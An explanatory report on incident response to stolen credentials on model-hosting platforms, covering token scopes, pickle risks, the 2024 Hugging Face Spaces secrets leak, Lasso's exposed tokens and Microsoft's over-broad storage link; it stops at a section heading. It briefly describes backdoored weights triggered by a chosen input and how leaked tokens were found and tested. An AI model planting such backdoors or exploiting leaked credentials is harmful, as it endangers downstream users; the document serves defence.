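# Responding to stolen credentials on platforms that host machine-learning models

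## How shared model platforms work and what responders do after a theft

A shared model platform is a service where many users store, publish and run machine-learning models, datasets and applications. The best known is Hugging Face, whose public site, the Hub, holds over two million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications by the company's own count. Replicate and ModelScope are smaller. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a security study of all three platforms, reports about 25,000 public applications on Replicate and about 8,000 on ModelScope. Companies and researchers download files from these sites and build them into their own products, so one altered file can reach many machines.

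The platforms also hold credentials. An access token is a string that lets a program act as a user or a service. A secret is any credential its owner keeps private, including tokens, passwords, cloud keys and signing keys. Whoever steals one can do what its owner could do, and the thief's actions will appear in the platform's logs under the owner's name. Responders therefore have to disable the stolen credential and find out whether anyone used it to change files that other people rely on.

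The fullest public record of such a response comes from July 2026, when an intruder took credentials for cloud services and server clusters from Hugging Face itself (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026). Understanding this or any other case requires knowing what a platform stores and what each credential gives access to.

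### One repository, from upload to download

Larkfield, an invented company, trains a model to sort customers' emails by urgency and publishes it in a repository called larkfield/triage. A repository is a folder with a recorded history. The largest file in this one holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. The repository also contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model takes as input, and a configuration file with the settings that software needs to rebuild the model with its weights. These are all artefacts, stored items that others use, and a change to any of them can change what the model does. For example, a tokenizer that maps words to the wrong pieces will spoil the model's output even if the weights are unchanged.

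A Larkfield engineer uploads the files with a user token. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three roles for these tokens. A read token gives access to every repository the engineer can read, including private ones. A write token also allows changes to every repository the engineer can change. A fine-grained token covers only the resources its owner picked, such as one model in one organisation. The role determines how much a thief can reach. If the engineer also has write access at two other organisations, someone who steals a write token can change repositories there too. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets*, a July 2026 changelog entry, announced ready-made sets of permissions for fine-grained tokens, from read-only to full access.

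The upload becomes a commit, a snapshot of the repository that also points to the snapshot before it. Git, the version-control software the platform uses, names each commit by a digest. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, and it changes if any byte changes. A commit's digest covers its contents and the previous commit's name, so nobody can edit an old commit without changing its name.

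Most people who download the model never type its commit hash (the digest). A request can specify a branch, a tag or a commit hash, and Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* gives the branch called main as the default for storage requests. That branch points to whatever was committed to it last. A tag such as v1.1 can also change, because a person with write access can usually delete it and attach it to a different commit. Only the commit hash always refers to the same version. If a thief commits altered files in July, a customer who requests the hash they recorded in March will still get the March files, while a customer who requests main will get the thief's. Using a recorded hash helps only if that version was good, and a customer who first recorded the hash after the theft may have pinned the altered file.

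The weights are too big for Git. A small pointer file stays in the repository while the data goes to remote storage such as Amazon S3, according to *Xet*, Hugging Face's documentation of its storage system. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* adds that each pointer records the large file's size and its SHA-256 digest, a standard type of fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The storage system then cuts the file into chunks, groups new chunks into 64-megabyte blocks and stores each block under its own digest. Different repositories can share a block, so Hugging Face stores identical data once.

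The history and the weights are therefore stored in two places, with different credentials for each. To upload weights, the engineer's software sends the user token and receives a storage token, which expires after a set time and covers a single repository and revision. Hugging Face issues a storage token with write scope only if the user token already has write access to that repository. The platform's own services reach the storage with cloud keys, which Larkfield never sees and which may cover more than one repository.

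This split affects how responders look for tampering. A thief with the engineer's write token makes a new commit with a new pointer. Every digest then matches its file, so responders can find the change only by comparing the files with an earlier version. A thief with a cloud key could in principle overwrite the stored bytes without making a commit. The history would look untouched, but the digest of the downloaded file would no longer match the one in the pointer. To detect both kinds of tampering, responders have to compare versions and recompute digests.

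### The application, the pipeline and other companies' keys

Larkfield also runs a small web page where visitors can paste an email and see how the model rates it. Hugging Face calls such an application a Space. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, a Space's code is stored in an ordinary Git repository, and the platform rebuilds and restarts the application after every commit. Anyone who can write to that repository can therefore run code inside the application.

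The application may also use keys to other services, such as a customer database at one company and a messaging service for alerts at another. Hugging Face tells owners to enter these keys as secrets on the settings page, which does not display them again, and copies of the Space do not inherit them. But the running program still has to use the keys, so in most Spaces it receives each one as an environment variable, a named value that the program can read. Code that a thief adds to the application can also read these values.

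Across a million and a half applications, the platform stores keys to many other people's databases, cloud accounts and paid services, many of them run by companies that have no dealings with the platform. After a theft, the platform can cancel the tokens it issued, but it can't cancel Larkfield's database key. It can only tell Larkfield, which then has to act. Careful owners are exposed too. Gu and colleagues scanned 972,546 public applications and flagged 936 that had followed the official instructions for secrets but may still have leaked credentials through publicly readable logs. Manual checks of a sample confirmed many of the leaks.

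The repository has a pipeline behind it, the automated steps that process data, train models, or build and publish software. Larkfield's pipeline runs every Sunday. It collects the week's corrected emails, retrains the model and commits the new weights to main. It needs one credential to read the emails and another to write to the repository. Teams have usually stored the write token as a secret in the build system, where it stays all week even though the pipeline uses it for only an hour. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) announced an alternative in June, in which the build service confirms the identity of each run and the Hub issues a short-lived token. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but a person who can edit the pipeline's instructions can still publish through it.

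Some pipelines use credentials that the user never handles. Gu and colleagues describe how applications that train models for visitors save each model to the visitor's account with credentials that the platform manages. An intruder in that part of the platform could write to Larkfield's account without stealing anything from Larkfield.

At the end of the chain, a customer downloads the model. The customer doesn't need a credential because larkfield/triage is public; a private repository would require a token with read access.

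### Revocation, rotation and what they leave working

Revoking a credential makes it stop working. Rotating it takes longer. The owner issues a new credential, moves every dependent system to it and then revokes the old one. Moving the systems takes the most time, because somebody has to know where the old credential was in use. For this reason, Hugging Face recommends one token per application or use. If Larkfield's pipeline, notebook and web page all share a token, revoking it breaks all three at once, so people hesitate to revoke it.

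Responders can easily mistake the scope of a revocation. An administrator of an organisation on Hugging Face's Enterprise plan can permanently revoke a member's token, but according to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, this only blocks the token from that organisation, and it still works everywhere else. The owner can disable it everywhere by deleting or refreshing it. Anyone who finds the token can also do this by submitting it to a public revocation service, even with no rights over the account. The token then stops working immediately and the owner gets an email. Administrators can also "deny" a token under an approval policy, a milder measure that they can reverse later.

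Tokens that expire limit the damage even if no one revokes them. The browser login for Hugging Face's command-line tool now saves an expiring token and renews it while the user stays active. A stolen copy stops working when it expires, unless the thief also took whatever the software uses to renew it. The storage tokens described above expire too, but one issued a minute before responders revoked the user token may still work afterward, depending on whether the storage server checks back with the Hub. A cautious responder therefore assumes that the storage token could work until it expires.

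Unlike user tokens, which identify a person, service credentials identify a program. An organisation can create service accounts on Hugging Face for its automated jobs. The platform also runs its own programs that act across many accounts, so a single program's identity can reach the repositories of unrelated users. Gu and colleagues cite a flaw in an official Hugging Face application for converting models, which let attackers impersonate the conversion bot.

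Signing keys need separate treatment. A signing key is a private key used to sign tokens or files so that others will accept them, and anyone who steals it can create new valid ones. Revoking every token the thief is known to have used therefore achieves little. Responders have to replace the key and get every system that trusted the old one to reject it. The same applies to the keys some developers use to sign model files.

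Signed tokens can be hard to withdraw even when no key has been stolen. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face used stateless tokens to admit visitors to applications. A server accepts a stateless token if its signature is valid, without looking it up in a list. When an application passed to a new owner, the old tokens stayed valid, so a previous owner could create tokens before the transfer and use them to keep access. Without a list, the server has nowhere to record that a token has been withdrawn, so the token works until it expires or the signing key is changed.

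### Files that run code and files that hold data

What a thief can do with write access to larkfield/triage depends partly on the format of the weights. Pickle is an old and very common format, and the default for PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can call functions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that a malicious pickle can run arbitrary code on the machine that opens it.

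The Hub scans each uploaded pickle file without running it, lists the outside functions it would import, and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face says this scan is not foolproof and that users are still responsible for checking files. It also suggests relying on signed commits, but notes that a signature guarantees where a file came from, not that the file is safe. After a theft, a signature may not guarantee even the file's origin, so responders first need to establish whether the thief got the signing key.

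Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to replace pickle. A safetensors file consists of a short header in JSON (a plain text format for structured data) followed by raw numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that the file has no executable content, so loading it cannot run code. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the library, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the results allowed all three to adopt it as their standard.

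Pickle is still in use. PyTorch offers a restricted loader that rejects most pickle instructions, but *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickles, cites a finding that this loader blocks 15% of the files on Hugging Face. Users whose model is among those files have a reason to turn the protection off.

A responder's work depends on the format of the file the thief replaced. If it was a pickle file, every machine that loaded it may have run the thief's code, and any credentials on those machines may have been stolen too. The incident has then spread to the customers. If it was a safetensors file, loading it cannot have run the thief's code, but the thief may have changed the numbers in it. The new numbers could contain a backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears. For example, Larkfield's model might rate every email as urgent except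 those from one sender. Neither a safe format nor a scanner that looks for code protects against this.

### The order of the response

The general reference for responding to intrusions is SP 800-61, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current version, Revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The 2012 edition described response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and review. That suited a time when most incidents were narrow and over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the new edition spreads the work over six continuous functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organisations apply lessons at any point, without waiting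 for the incident to end.

Revision 3 deliberately includes little procedural detail, because the details vary too much between organisations and go out of date too fast. In one of its example incidents, which is close to the subject of this report, an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software provider and puts its customers' data at risk. However, it has no chapter on model weights, and there is still demand for more specific guidance. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked incident-response playbooks for AI supply chains third among the most cost-effective things to develop.

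The table below shows roughly how NIST's recommendations apply to a stolen write token at Larkfield. In the sixth row, a trusted copy is a version, or its recorded digest, that is known to predate the intrusion and to have been out of the intruder's reach.

| Step | NIST function | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Detect | Notices a commit that no employee made and declares an incident |
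| Preserve evidence | Respond | Copies logs, token records and disk images to a separate place |
| Contain | Respond | Cuts the affected machine off from the network and stops the Sunday pipeline |
| Revoke and rotate | Respond | Kills the token everywhere and replaces each secret that the machine could read |
| Investigate | Respond | Works out when the thief first had access and lists every change since |
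| Verify artefacts | Recover | Compares weights, tokenizer, configuration and code with a trusted copy |
| Restore | Recover | Puts good files back on main and rebuilds the application from clean sources |
| Notify | Respond and Recover | Tells downloaders which commits to avoid and tells others whose secrets were exposed |

In a real response the steps overlap, and the hardest decisions concern the second, third and fourth rows. Isolating a compromised machine, then copying its disk and memory, shuts out the intruder while preserving evidence of which secrets the intruder read there. Deleting the machine immediately is the natural reaction, and it also removes the intruder, but it destroys that evidence, so Larkfield then has to assume that every secret on the machine was stolen. Model platforms make this mistake easy. A Space has only temporary disk space by default and restarts after each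 commit, so an owner who hurriedly commits cleaned-up code may erase the evidence.

A thief can use a stolen token until somebody revokes it. Nelson and colleagues accept that a team may sometimes watch an intruder to learn more, but they describe this as a trade-off against quick recovery. They warn that delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain further access or break into other systems, and they want the team to discuss the plan with the legal department first. Watching seems hard to justify when the token gives write access to a public repository, because strangers may be downloading altered files the whole time.

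The two aims conflict less for tokens than for machines. Revoking a token destroys almost no evidence, because Hugging Face keeps revoked tokens in an organisation's listing, where administrators can still view them. Larkfield can note the token's permissions, revoke it within minutes and study the logs afterwards. Rotation needs more care, because an intruder who is still inside the build system when Larkfield puts the new token there will get that one too. Larkfield should therefore revoke the old token early and put its replacement only on machines it has already isolated and rebuilt.

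The investigation's most useful result for verification is the earliest date on which the thief could have used the token. Responders can look for a trusted copy among the commits made before that date, and they need to check everything after it. If Larkfield puts the date a week too late, it may restore the thief's file as the clean copy. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to look for signs of intrusion beyond the systems they already know about, and say that a superficial search can let an incident continue indefinitely on other targets. They also ask responders to check backups before restoring from them, and to check the restored systems before putting them back into use.

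Notification is last in the table, but it should start earlier. NIST's guidance calls for an initial notice and then regular updates, within any legal deadlines. When customers store secrets on a model platform, notifying them quickly is also part of containment. The database key that Larkfield kept in its Space works until Larkfield revokes it, and if the theft happened at the platform, Larkfield will not know to revoke it until the platform notifies it. The notice also has to give downloaders the affected commits and the digests of the good files, because moving main back to a good commit does not fix the weights a customer downloaded on Tuesday.

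## Hugging Face, 2024: exposed Spaces secrets

On 31 May 2024, Hugging Face announced in a short notice, *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024), that it had earlier that week detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its platform for running users' applications. The access involved secrets that owners store there for their applications, and the company suspected that the intruder had read some of them. It revoked "a number of" Hugging Face tokens found among those secrets and emailed the tokens' owners. It also advised users to replace any key or token, brought in outside forensic specialists, and reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities.

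### What the company knew and what it suspected

Hugging Face wrote that a subset of the secrets "could have been accessed without authorization". It was sure that somebody had got into the system but only suspected that they had read secrets, and it gave no evidence on whether anyone had used one. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* opened with the company's caution but later described what "the secrets leaked" included, which made the theft sound somewhat more certain. The title of Hugging Face's own disclosure also calls the incident a leak.

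Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) read the notice more strictly in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, a paper on how AI agents handle credentials. They argue that the notice supports the claim that Hugging Face treated the credentials as potentially exposed, but does not establish that the intruder took or abused every secret. The notice's wording does not establish that any secret was stolen.

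The revocations don't prove that the tokens were stolen, because a platform has good reason to revoke tokens even when it can't prove theft. A mistaken revocation breaks an application until its owner creates a new token, whereas a stolen write token left active could let a thief replace a model that thousands of people download.

Hugging Face did not disclose how many people were affected, how the intruder got in or how long the access lasted. SC Media asked about the first two and got no immediate answer, and TechTarget had received no reply by the time it published *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown*. TechTarget suggested that the scope could be substantial, since Hugging Face had urged all users to act. That is weak evidence, because a company that didn't yet know which secrets the intruder had read would give the same advice.

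These gaps made the advice harder to follow. Without the dates of the intrusion, an owner who had deleted a secret in April couldn't tell whether the intruder had got in early enough to read it, and an owner checking a cloud bill for strange charges didn't know how far back to look. Without knowing how the intruder got in, owners couldn't judge whether a new secret would be safer in the same Space than the old one. Hugging Face listed several infrastructure improvements but did not say it had closed the intruder's way in.

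An unrelated case on the company's forum shows how rotation can fail for this reason. The user pradhann reported that a stranger was using the OpenAI key from their Space, and that changing the key had not helped. Someone replied that a Space's settings can be either private secrets or public variables, and told pradhann to revoke the key, delete the variable and store a new key as a secret. If that diagnosis was right, pradhann had been publishing each replacement key.

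In 2024, Hugging Face also did not mention any check of models or datasets, whereas its July 2026 notice does report on tampering. Nor did it say whether the revoked tokens allowed changes. If some did, a thief could have committed altered files before the revocation, and revoking the token would not have undone those commits. Owners therefore had to check their own repositories. According to Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* (August 2024), Enterprise customers had audit logs with the username, location, IP address and action behind each change. Everyone else had the commit history, where the author's name is unreliable because anyone who can push to a repository can put another person's name on an unsigned commit.

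### Removing organisation tokens

Hugging Face announced that it had completely removed organisation tokens, saying the change improved tracing and auditing. An organisation token belonged to a whole organisation, so if five employees and two programs shared one, a suspicious commit could have come from any of them or from a thief. With personal tokens, responders can at least start from one account.

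Hugging Face had planned this change before the intrusion. In the forum thread *Organization API token deprecation*, a customer, frisokingma, asked why organisation tokens were going away. A staff member answered that the company would first ship tokens with a limited scope and then drop the old ones. The customer worried about what would happen to an automated job when the employee whose token it used left. The staff member suggested creating a user account for the machine, but frisokingma pointed out that this works badly for models such as Meta's Llama, whose developer wants a real name and a matching email address before it grants access.

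Another user later asked in the thread whether, after "the recent security incident", Hugging Face had revoked the existing organisation tokens or turned them into personal tokens that the organisation's administrators could not see. No reply follows, though the answer would have mattered to an administrator trying to list every credential that needed replacing.

By September 2025, Hugging Face's documentation described organisation tokens as deprecated. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Service Accounts for Enterprise organizations* (2026) introduced service accounts, a proper substitute for automated jobs. Service accounts use only fine-grained tokens and are not available to customers on cheaper plans.

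### Encrypting the secrets

Hugging Face also introduced a key management service for Spaces secrets, a separate system that holds encryption keys and controls who may use them. The company did not publish its design, but such services usually work similarly. When an owner saves a secret, the platform encrypts it and stores only the encrypted version in its database. When the application starts, the platform requests the service's help to decrypt the secret. The service checks that the request comes from a program with permission, records it, and allows the decryption.

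An intruder who copies the database then gets text they cannot read. But the program that starts applications needs permission to decrypt their secrets, so an intruder who takes over that program gets the same permission. An intruder inside a running application doesn't need the service, because the application already has its secrets in readable form. Encryption also couldn't protect any secret that somebody had copied before the change, so owners still had to replace those.

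Decryption logs may help responders as much as the encryption does. If the service logs every decryption, investigators can identify the secrets decrypted during an intruder's session and warn their owners individually. They could then say which secrets were accessed, rather than that some "could have been accessed", provided that the intruder had no other way to read the secrets and could not alter the log.

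Kenney and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement in the product of their own company, Corvic AI. An application never receives the credential. It names the outside service it needs to reach, and the platform adds the credential to the outgoing request only if the request is going to that service's registered address. All 16 checks the researchers ran in September 2026 had the expected result. Test code made an authenticated request to GitHub but found no credential in its environment variables, the files searched or the request it had prepared.

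The product's makers ran this small test themselves, and they acknowledge that the design has limits. A thief who controls the application can still send requests through the platform, and a token with write permission keeps it. The product also adds credentials as headers in web requests, which works for an OpenAI key but not for most databases, because they use their own connection methods.

### Finding leaked tokens

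Hugging Face also expanded its system for identifying and invalidating leaked tokens. It now runs TruffleHog, a tool that searches files for credentials, on every push to a repository. TruffleHog tests each credential it finds with the service that issued it. Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning* explains that the owner gets an email only if the credential works, although a failed test may be due to a network error. Users can turn these emails off.

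According to Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, the platform automatically and immediately revokes any Hugging Face token that an Enterprise organisation pushes to a public repository or storage bucket. Other users get the email and have to act on it themselves. Ayrey's company makes TruffleHog and works with Hugging Face on the scanning.

Scanning helps when people publish a token by mistake. It would not have detected the May 2024 intruder, who had access to the platform's private store of secrets, unless the intruder had later posted a stolen token where the scanner could find it.

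### Fine-grained tokens and the promise to end the old ones

Hugging Face advised users to switch to fine-grained tokens, which it called the new default. A token's permissions determine how much someone has to check after it is stolen. Suppose an engineer can write to 40 repositories, but their Space only needs to download one private model. If a thief steals the engineer's write token from the Space, someone has to check all 40 repositories for changes. A thief who steals a fine-grained token that can only read that model could copy the model but couldn't use the token to change anything.

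In May 2024 Hugging Face planned to deprecate "classic" read and write tokens completely "in the near future", as soon as fine-grained tokens had the same features. It had not done so by August 2026, when its documentation still offered read and write tokens to everyone, though it recommended using only fine-grained ones in production. Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can refuse classic tokens for their own resources, but the default setting accepts them.

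Fine-grained tokens can also have a broad scope. Hugging Face's presets, for example, include one called Full Access. An organisation that bars classic tokens may still admit very broad ones unless its administrators also review the permissions.

### Three secrets in one Space

Suppose Larkfield's email-sorting page was one of the affected Spaces. It held a Hugging Face token for downloading a private version of the model, an OpenAI key for drafting replies, and the password to Larkfield's customer database.

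Hugging Face can revoke only the token it issued. When it does, every copy stops working at once. Larkfield gets an email, and the page fails the next time it tries to download the model. An engineer then creates a new token, preferably one that can read only that model.

A thief who has already copied the OpenAI key can still use it after Larkfield deletes it from the Space, or deletes the whole Space, because the key is checked by OpenAI's servers. Larkfield has to revoke the key through its OpenAI account, but it has four keys there and must first work out which one the Space was using. Hugging Face hides saved secrets on the Space's settings page, so Larkfield needs its own record of which key it used.

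According to the record, the same key also runs a weekly report and a colleague's notebook. Ideally, Larkfield would give both a new key before revoking the old one. But the colleague is on leave, and while the old key works, a thief could run up charges or do anything else the key allows. Larkfield should probably revoke the key immediately and accept that the notebook will break.

The database password could do the most harm because it gives access to customer records. Larkfield chose the password itself, so there may be no issuer to contact. Changing it will cut off every program that still uses the old one, and many databases keep existing connections open after a password change. It is safer to create a second database account, move the web page and the billing program to it, disable the old account and then close any connection still open under it. Larkfield also needs to search the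 database's logs for unfamiliar addresses, because replacing the password won't show whether anyone has used it.

The test version of the Space also needs the new database password, which is easy to miss because a colleague entered the old one there separately after duplicating the Space.

Hugging Face's email would have warned Larkfield only about the token, but Larkfield could reasonably infer that the other two secrets in the Space were also at risk. Hugging Face mentioned emailing only users whose tokens it had revoked, so an owner whose Space held an OpenAI key and a database password, but no Hugging Face token, may have had to rely on seeing the public notice.

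### When another company issued the key

A platform can sometimes do more than warn the owner, depending on which company issued the credential. In March 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub (2026) extended a service that lets anyone submit exposed GitHub tokens, including other people's. GitHub automatically revokes each valid token, records this in the owner's security log and cannot reactivate the token. If Larkfield's Space had held a GitHub token, Hugging Face could have used a service like this to disable it without waiting for Larkfield. GitHub's service does not accept OpenAI keys or database passwords.

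Other issuers leave the decision to the customer. When GitHub finds a key for the cloud provider Volcengine in a public repository, it forwards the key to Volcengine, which emails the customer but leaves the key unchanged (GitHub, 2024). This avoids breaking a customer's live service without warning, but a thief can keep using the key until the customer acts.

OpenAI faced the same limit in July 2026, when it found Hugging Face credentials during an investigation and had to ask Hugging Face for help revoking them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had already revoked them.

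Ayrey's scan of the public datasets on Hugging Face found 221,303 working credentials, including all three kinds of secret in Larkfield's Space: 787 Hugging Face tokens, 742 OpenAI keys and 8,594 database logins. People had exposed these in public files, without any intrusion into the platform, but they still needed replacing. Ayrey attributes much of the problem to owners who received a warning and never revoked the credential. There were too many credentials for Ayrey's team to write to each owner, so it is asking the issuing companies to revoke them in bulk. That helps less with database passwords, which often only the database's owner can change.

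## Write credentials left in public: Hugging Face tokens and a Microsoft storage link

The intruder of May 2024 had to get into a private store of secrets, but many owners publish their credentials themselves in a notebook, script or download link. Nobody gets an alert when a stranger copies one, and it may stay public for months or years before somebody reports it. Responders then have to work out what a stranger could have changed in that time. In 2023, two security firms found public credentials that allowed changes to published models.

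### Hugging Face tokens in public code

In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security searched GitHub and Hugging Face for Hugging Face tokens, using a method described in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023). The tokens follow a known pattern, so an ordinary code search can find them. GitHub showed only the first 100 of about 2,400 matches, so the researchers split the search into many narrower ones to reach the rest. They then submitted each token to a Hugging Face service, which returned a working token's permissions and its owner's name, email address and organisations.

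The search found 1,681 working tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, and 77 of those could write to an organisation's repositories. The other 578 could presumably change only their owners' personal repositories.

The researchers had full read and write access to the organisations behind three well-known families of language models: Meta's Llama 2, BigScience Workshop's BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia. As proof, they created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation. They could also read more than 10,000 private models and change 14 datasets that users downloaded tens or hundreds of thousands of times a month.

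Lasso contacted the owners, and many revoked their tokens and deleted them from the public code the same day. This prevented only later misuse. Lanyado does not report how long the tokens had been public or whether any model maker later checked its repositories.

Lasso also tried some organisation tokens, the shared kind that Hugging Face removed in 2024. By November 2023 Hugging Face had announced that these tokens were deprecated, and they no longer worked for uploads. However, the check that rejected them at login was in Hugging Face's Python library, which runs on the user's own machine. With a small change to that library, the researchers could still download private models, including one of Microsoft's. Until Hugging Face fixed this after Lasso reported it, organisations could not safely ignore old tokens they had left in public code.

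### A link that could overwrite Microsoft's models

The second credential was a link to files stored on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure customers can share files through a link that contains a shared access signature (SAS). Anyone who has the link can use it. Its creator chooses which files it covers, what people may do with them and when it expires.

Microsoft's AI researchers put such a link in their GitHub repository, robust-models-transfer, so that readers could download image-recognition models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account instead of just the models. This exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages.

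The link also gave full control, so anyone who used it could delete or overwrite files, including the models. Wiz reports that the model files used the pickle format, so a replaced file could have run a thief's code on every machine that loaded it. Someone checking the GitHub repository would not have seen the replacement, because the models were stored outside it and overwriting them would not have created a commit.

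| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The link first appears on GitHub, set to expire on 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | A new expiry date replaces the old one: 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the link |
| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the link on GitHub |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible impact |
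| 18 September 2023 | The incident becomes public |

The link was public for 1,069 days before Microsoft revoked it. The extension in October 2021 probably created a second link, because the expiry date of an ordinary SAS link is fixed when someone signs it. If so, a thief who had copied the 2020 link would have lost access that October unless they also copied the new one. Wiz does not say whether the earlier link had the same permissions, so a careful review of the model files would start in July 2020.

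Microsoft (2023) says that the incident exposed no customer data, put no other internal services at risk and required no action from customers. It does not say whether anyone checked the model files or whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link, both of which matter to anyone who downloaded one of those models in 2022. The backups needed a separate response, because every password and key in them had been accessible to anyone with the link for as long as it had covered them.

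### Why such links are hard to list and revoke

The link was an account SAS. When someone creates one in Azure's web portal, their browser downloads the storage account's key and signs the link on their own computer, so Azure keeps no record of it. An administrator who inspects the storage account sees that it is private but has no list of the links that open it. Wiz adds that an intruder who briefly has access to the account key can sign their own link and use it to come back later.

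The administrator also can't cancel a single link. Azure accepts any link with a valid signature, so the only remedy is to replace the account key, which disables every link signed with it. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* warns that replacing the key also breaks all the applications that use it. Suppose Larkfield keeps its training emails in an Azure account and has given links to two contractors and its Sunday pipeline. Replacing the key cuts off all three. If an engineer who has since left also made a link for a customer, that link stops working too, and Larkfield will learn about it only when the customer reports the problem.

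Microsoft lets owners revoke some links separately. The owner can create a policy on the server and have links refer to it, and deleting the policy disables only those links. Microsoft recommended such policies after the incident, but its *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* states that they do not work with an account SAS, the type of link that Wiz found. The company now recommends a third type of link, which relies on a user's login credentials instead of the account key and, according to Wiz, lasts at most seven days.

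For responders, an account SAS resembles a token signed with a stolen signing key. Deleting the link from the web page does not disable it, and finding one link does not rule out others. Replacing the account key disables even the links nobody knows about.

### Credentials in hosted applications

Lasso searched two sites for one kind of token. Gu and colleagues searched the public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope for many kinds, using data they collected between September 2024 and December 2025. They searched source code and container images, which package an application with the other software it needs to run.

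The researchers found 938,602 applications on Hugging Face's official list, of which 713,613 had an image they could download. Replicate's list had only 5,325 applications, so they also looked up everything by the developers they already knew and tried the names of the top 5,000 GitHub accounts. That brought the Replicate total to 25,340 applications. They collected 19,412 images from Replicate but no source repositories, because Replicate does not host them. From ModelScope they took the code of 8,604 applications and 12 official template images. They then ran KeySentinel, an open-source secret scanner, on all the text files.

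The scanner found 3,418 different tokens in 4,846 applications. RSA private keys were the most common (662), followed by keys for the cloud provider Aliyun (145) and for Hugging Face (125).

| Where the tokens were | Different tokens |
|---|---|
| Source code on Hugging Face | 2,934 |
| Source code on ModelScope | 197 |
| Container images on Hugging Face | 357 |
| Container images on Replicate | 393 |

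These figures add up to 3,881, more than the total, presumably because some tokens appeared in more than one of the four places. Gu and colleagues do not report how many tokens still worked, so their count is not directly comparable with Lasso's 1,681.

A much larger figure in the paper, 253,755, counts the secrets that 132,853 Hugging Face applications use, not the secrets that leaked, and most of them may be safe. Of those applications, 936 were flagged for printing secrets in their logs. The researchers checked 500 of the 936 by hand and confirmed 94 leaks. At that rate, about 176 of the flagged applications were leaking. The true number may be higher, because the researchers dismissed some cases in which the application printed its key only after a failed request, and such a key has leaked if a request has failed even once.

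Hugging Face's Dev Mode lets developers edit a running application remotely. Of 1,807 public applications with Dev Mode switched on, 15 had access tokens in their logs that would have let a stranger edit the code and read the secrets. The web servers logged the tokens because Hugging Face passes them in the request address, which many common servers record in full by default.

A leaked token can also spread through copying. The researchers found an access token for the Replicate team's official Hugging Face account in the container image of an official Replicate application for training models. The same token was in the images of 76 other applications. Removing it from the first image would have left those 76 copies usable, but revoking it would have disabled every copy.

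### What secret scanners miss

Despite Hugging Face's TruffleHog scans, 2,934 tokens were still in the source code of its applications. Gu and colleagues conclude that the scanning has significant gaps. Their figures don't quite establish that, since the scanner may have found some of these tokens and the owners ignored the email alert.

Even so, several kinds of leak can get past this scanning. Hugging Face scans new or modified files at each push, so a file unchanged since before scanning began may never have been scanned. A token in a container image may come from a base image that somebody built elsewhere and never pushed to the repository. The scanner can't always confirm that a private key works, because the file often doesn't identify the server that would accept it, so the owner may get no email. Scanners that look for typical patterns miss secrets in unusual formats, such as the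 private web addresses that some messaging services use as credentials.

Hugging Face's automatic revocation for Enterprise organisations also doesn't cover many tokens. Ayrey's scan of public datasets found 787 working tokens, of which 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. About 700 came from other people's code or web pages that dataset creators had collected, and only 63 were in the token owner's own datasets. In most of these cases, a scanner that emails the person who pushed the file will reach someone who can't replace the token and may not know whose it is.

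Before the incident, Microsoft was already rescanning the full history of its public repositories. That scan had found the storage link, but the company wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. A separate scan on GitHub looked for links that led to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys. After the incident, Microsoft extended this second scan to links with overly broad permissions or distant expiry dates, since a scanner can detect both from the link itself. A link that lets anyone overwrite a model until 2051 is dangerous whatever else it leads to.

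Hugging Face and GitHub have public revocation services that let anyone who finds a token revoke it without tracking down its owner. GitHub's service accepts up to 1,000 tokens per request (*Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available*, 2025), so a single request could have covered all 349 working GitHub tokens that Ayrey found in the datasets. Of those tokens, 223 could change every repository their owners could. Azure's account links have no equivalent service, because only someone who controls the storage account can replace its key.

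### Finding the exposure window

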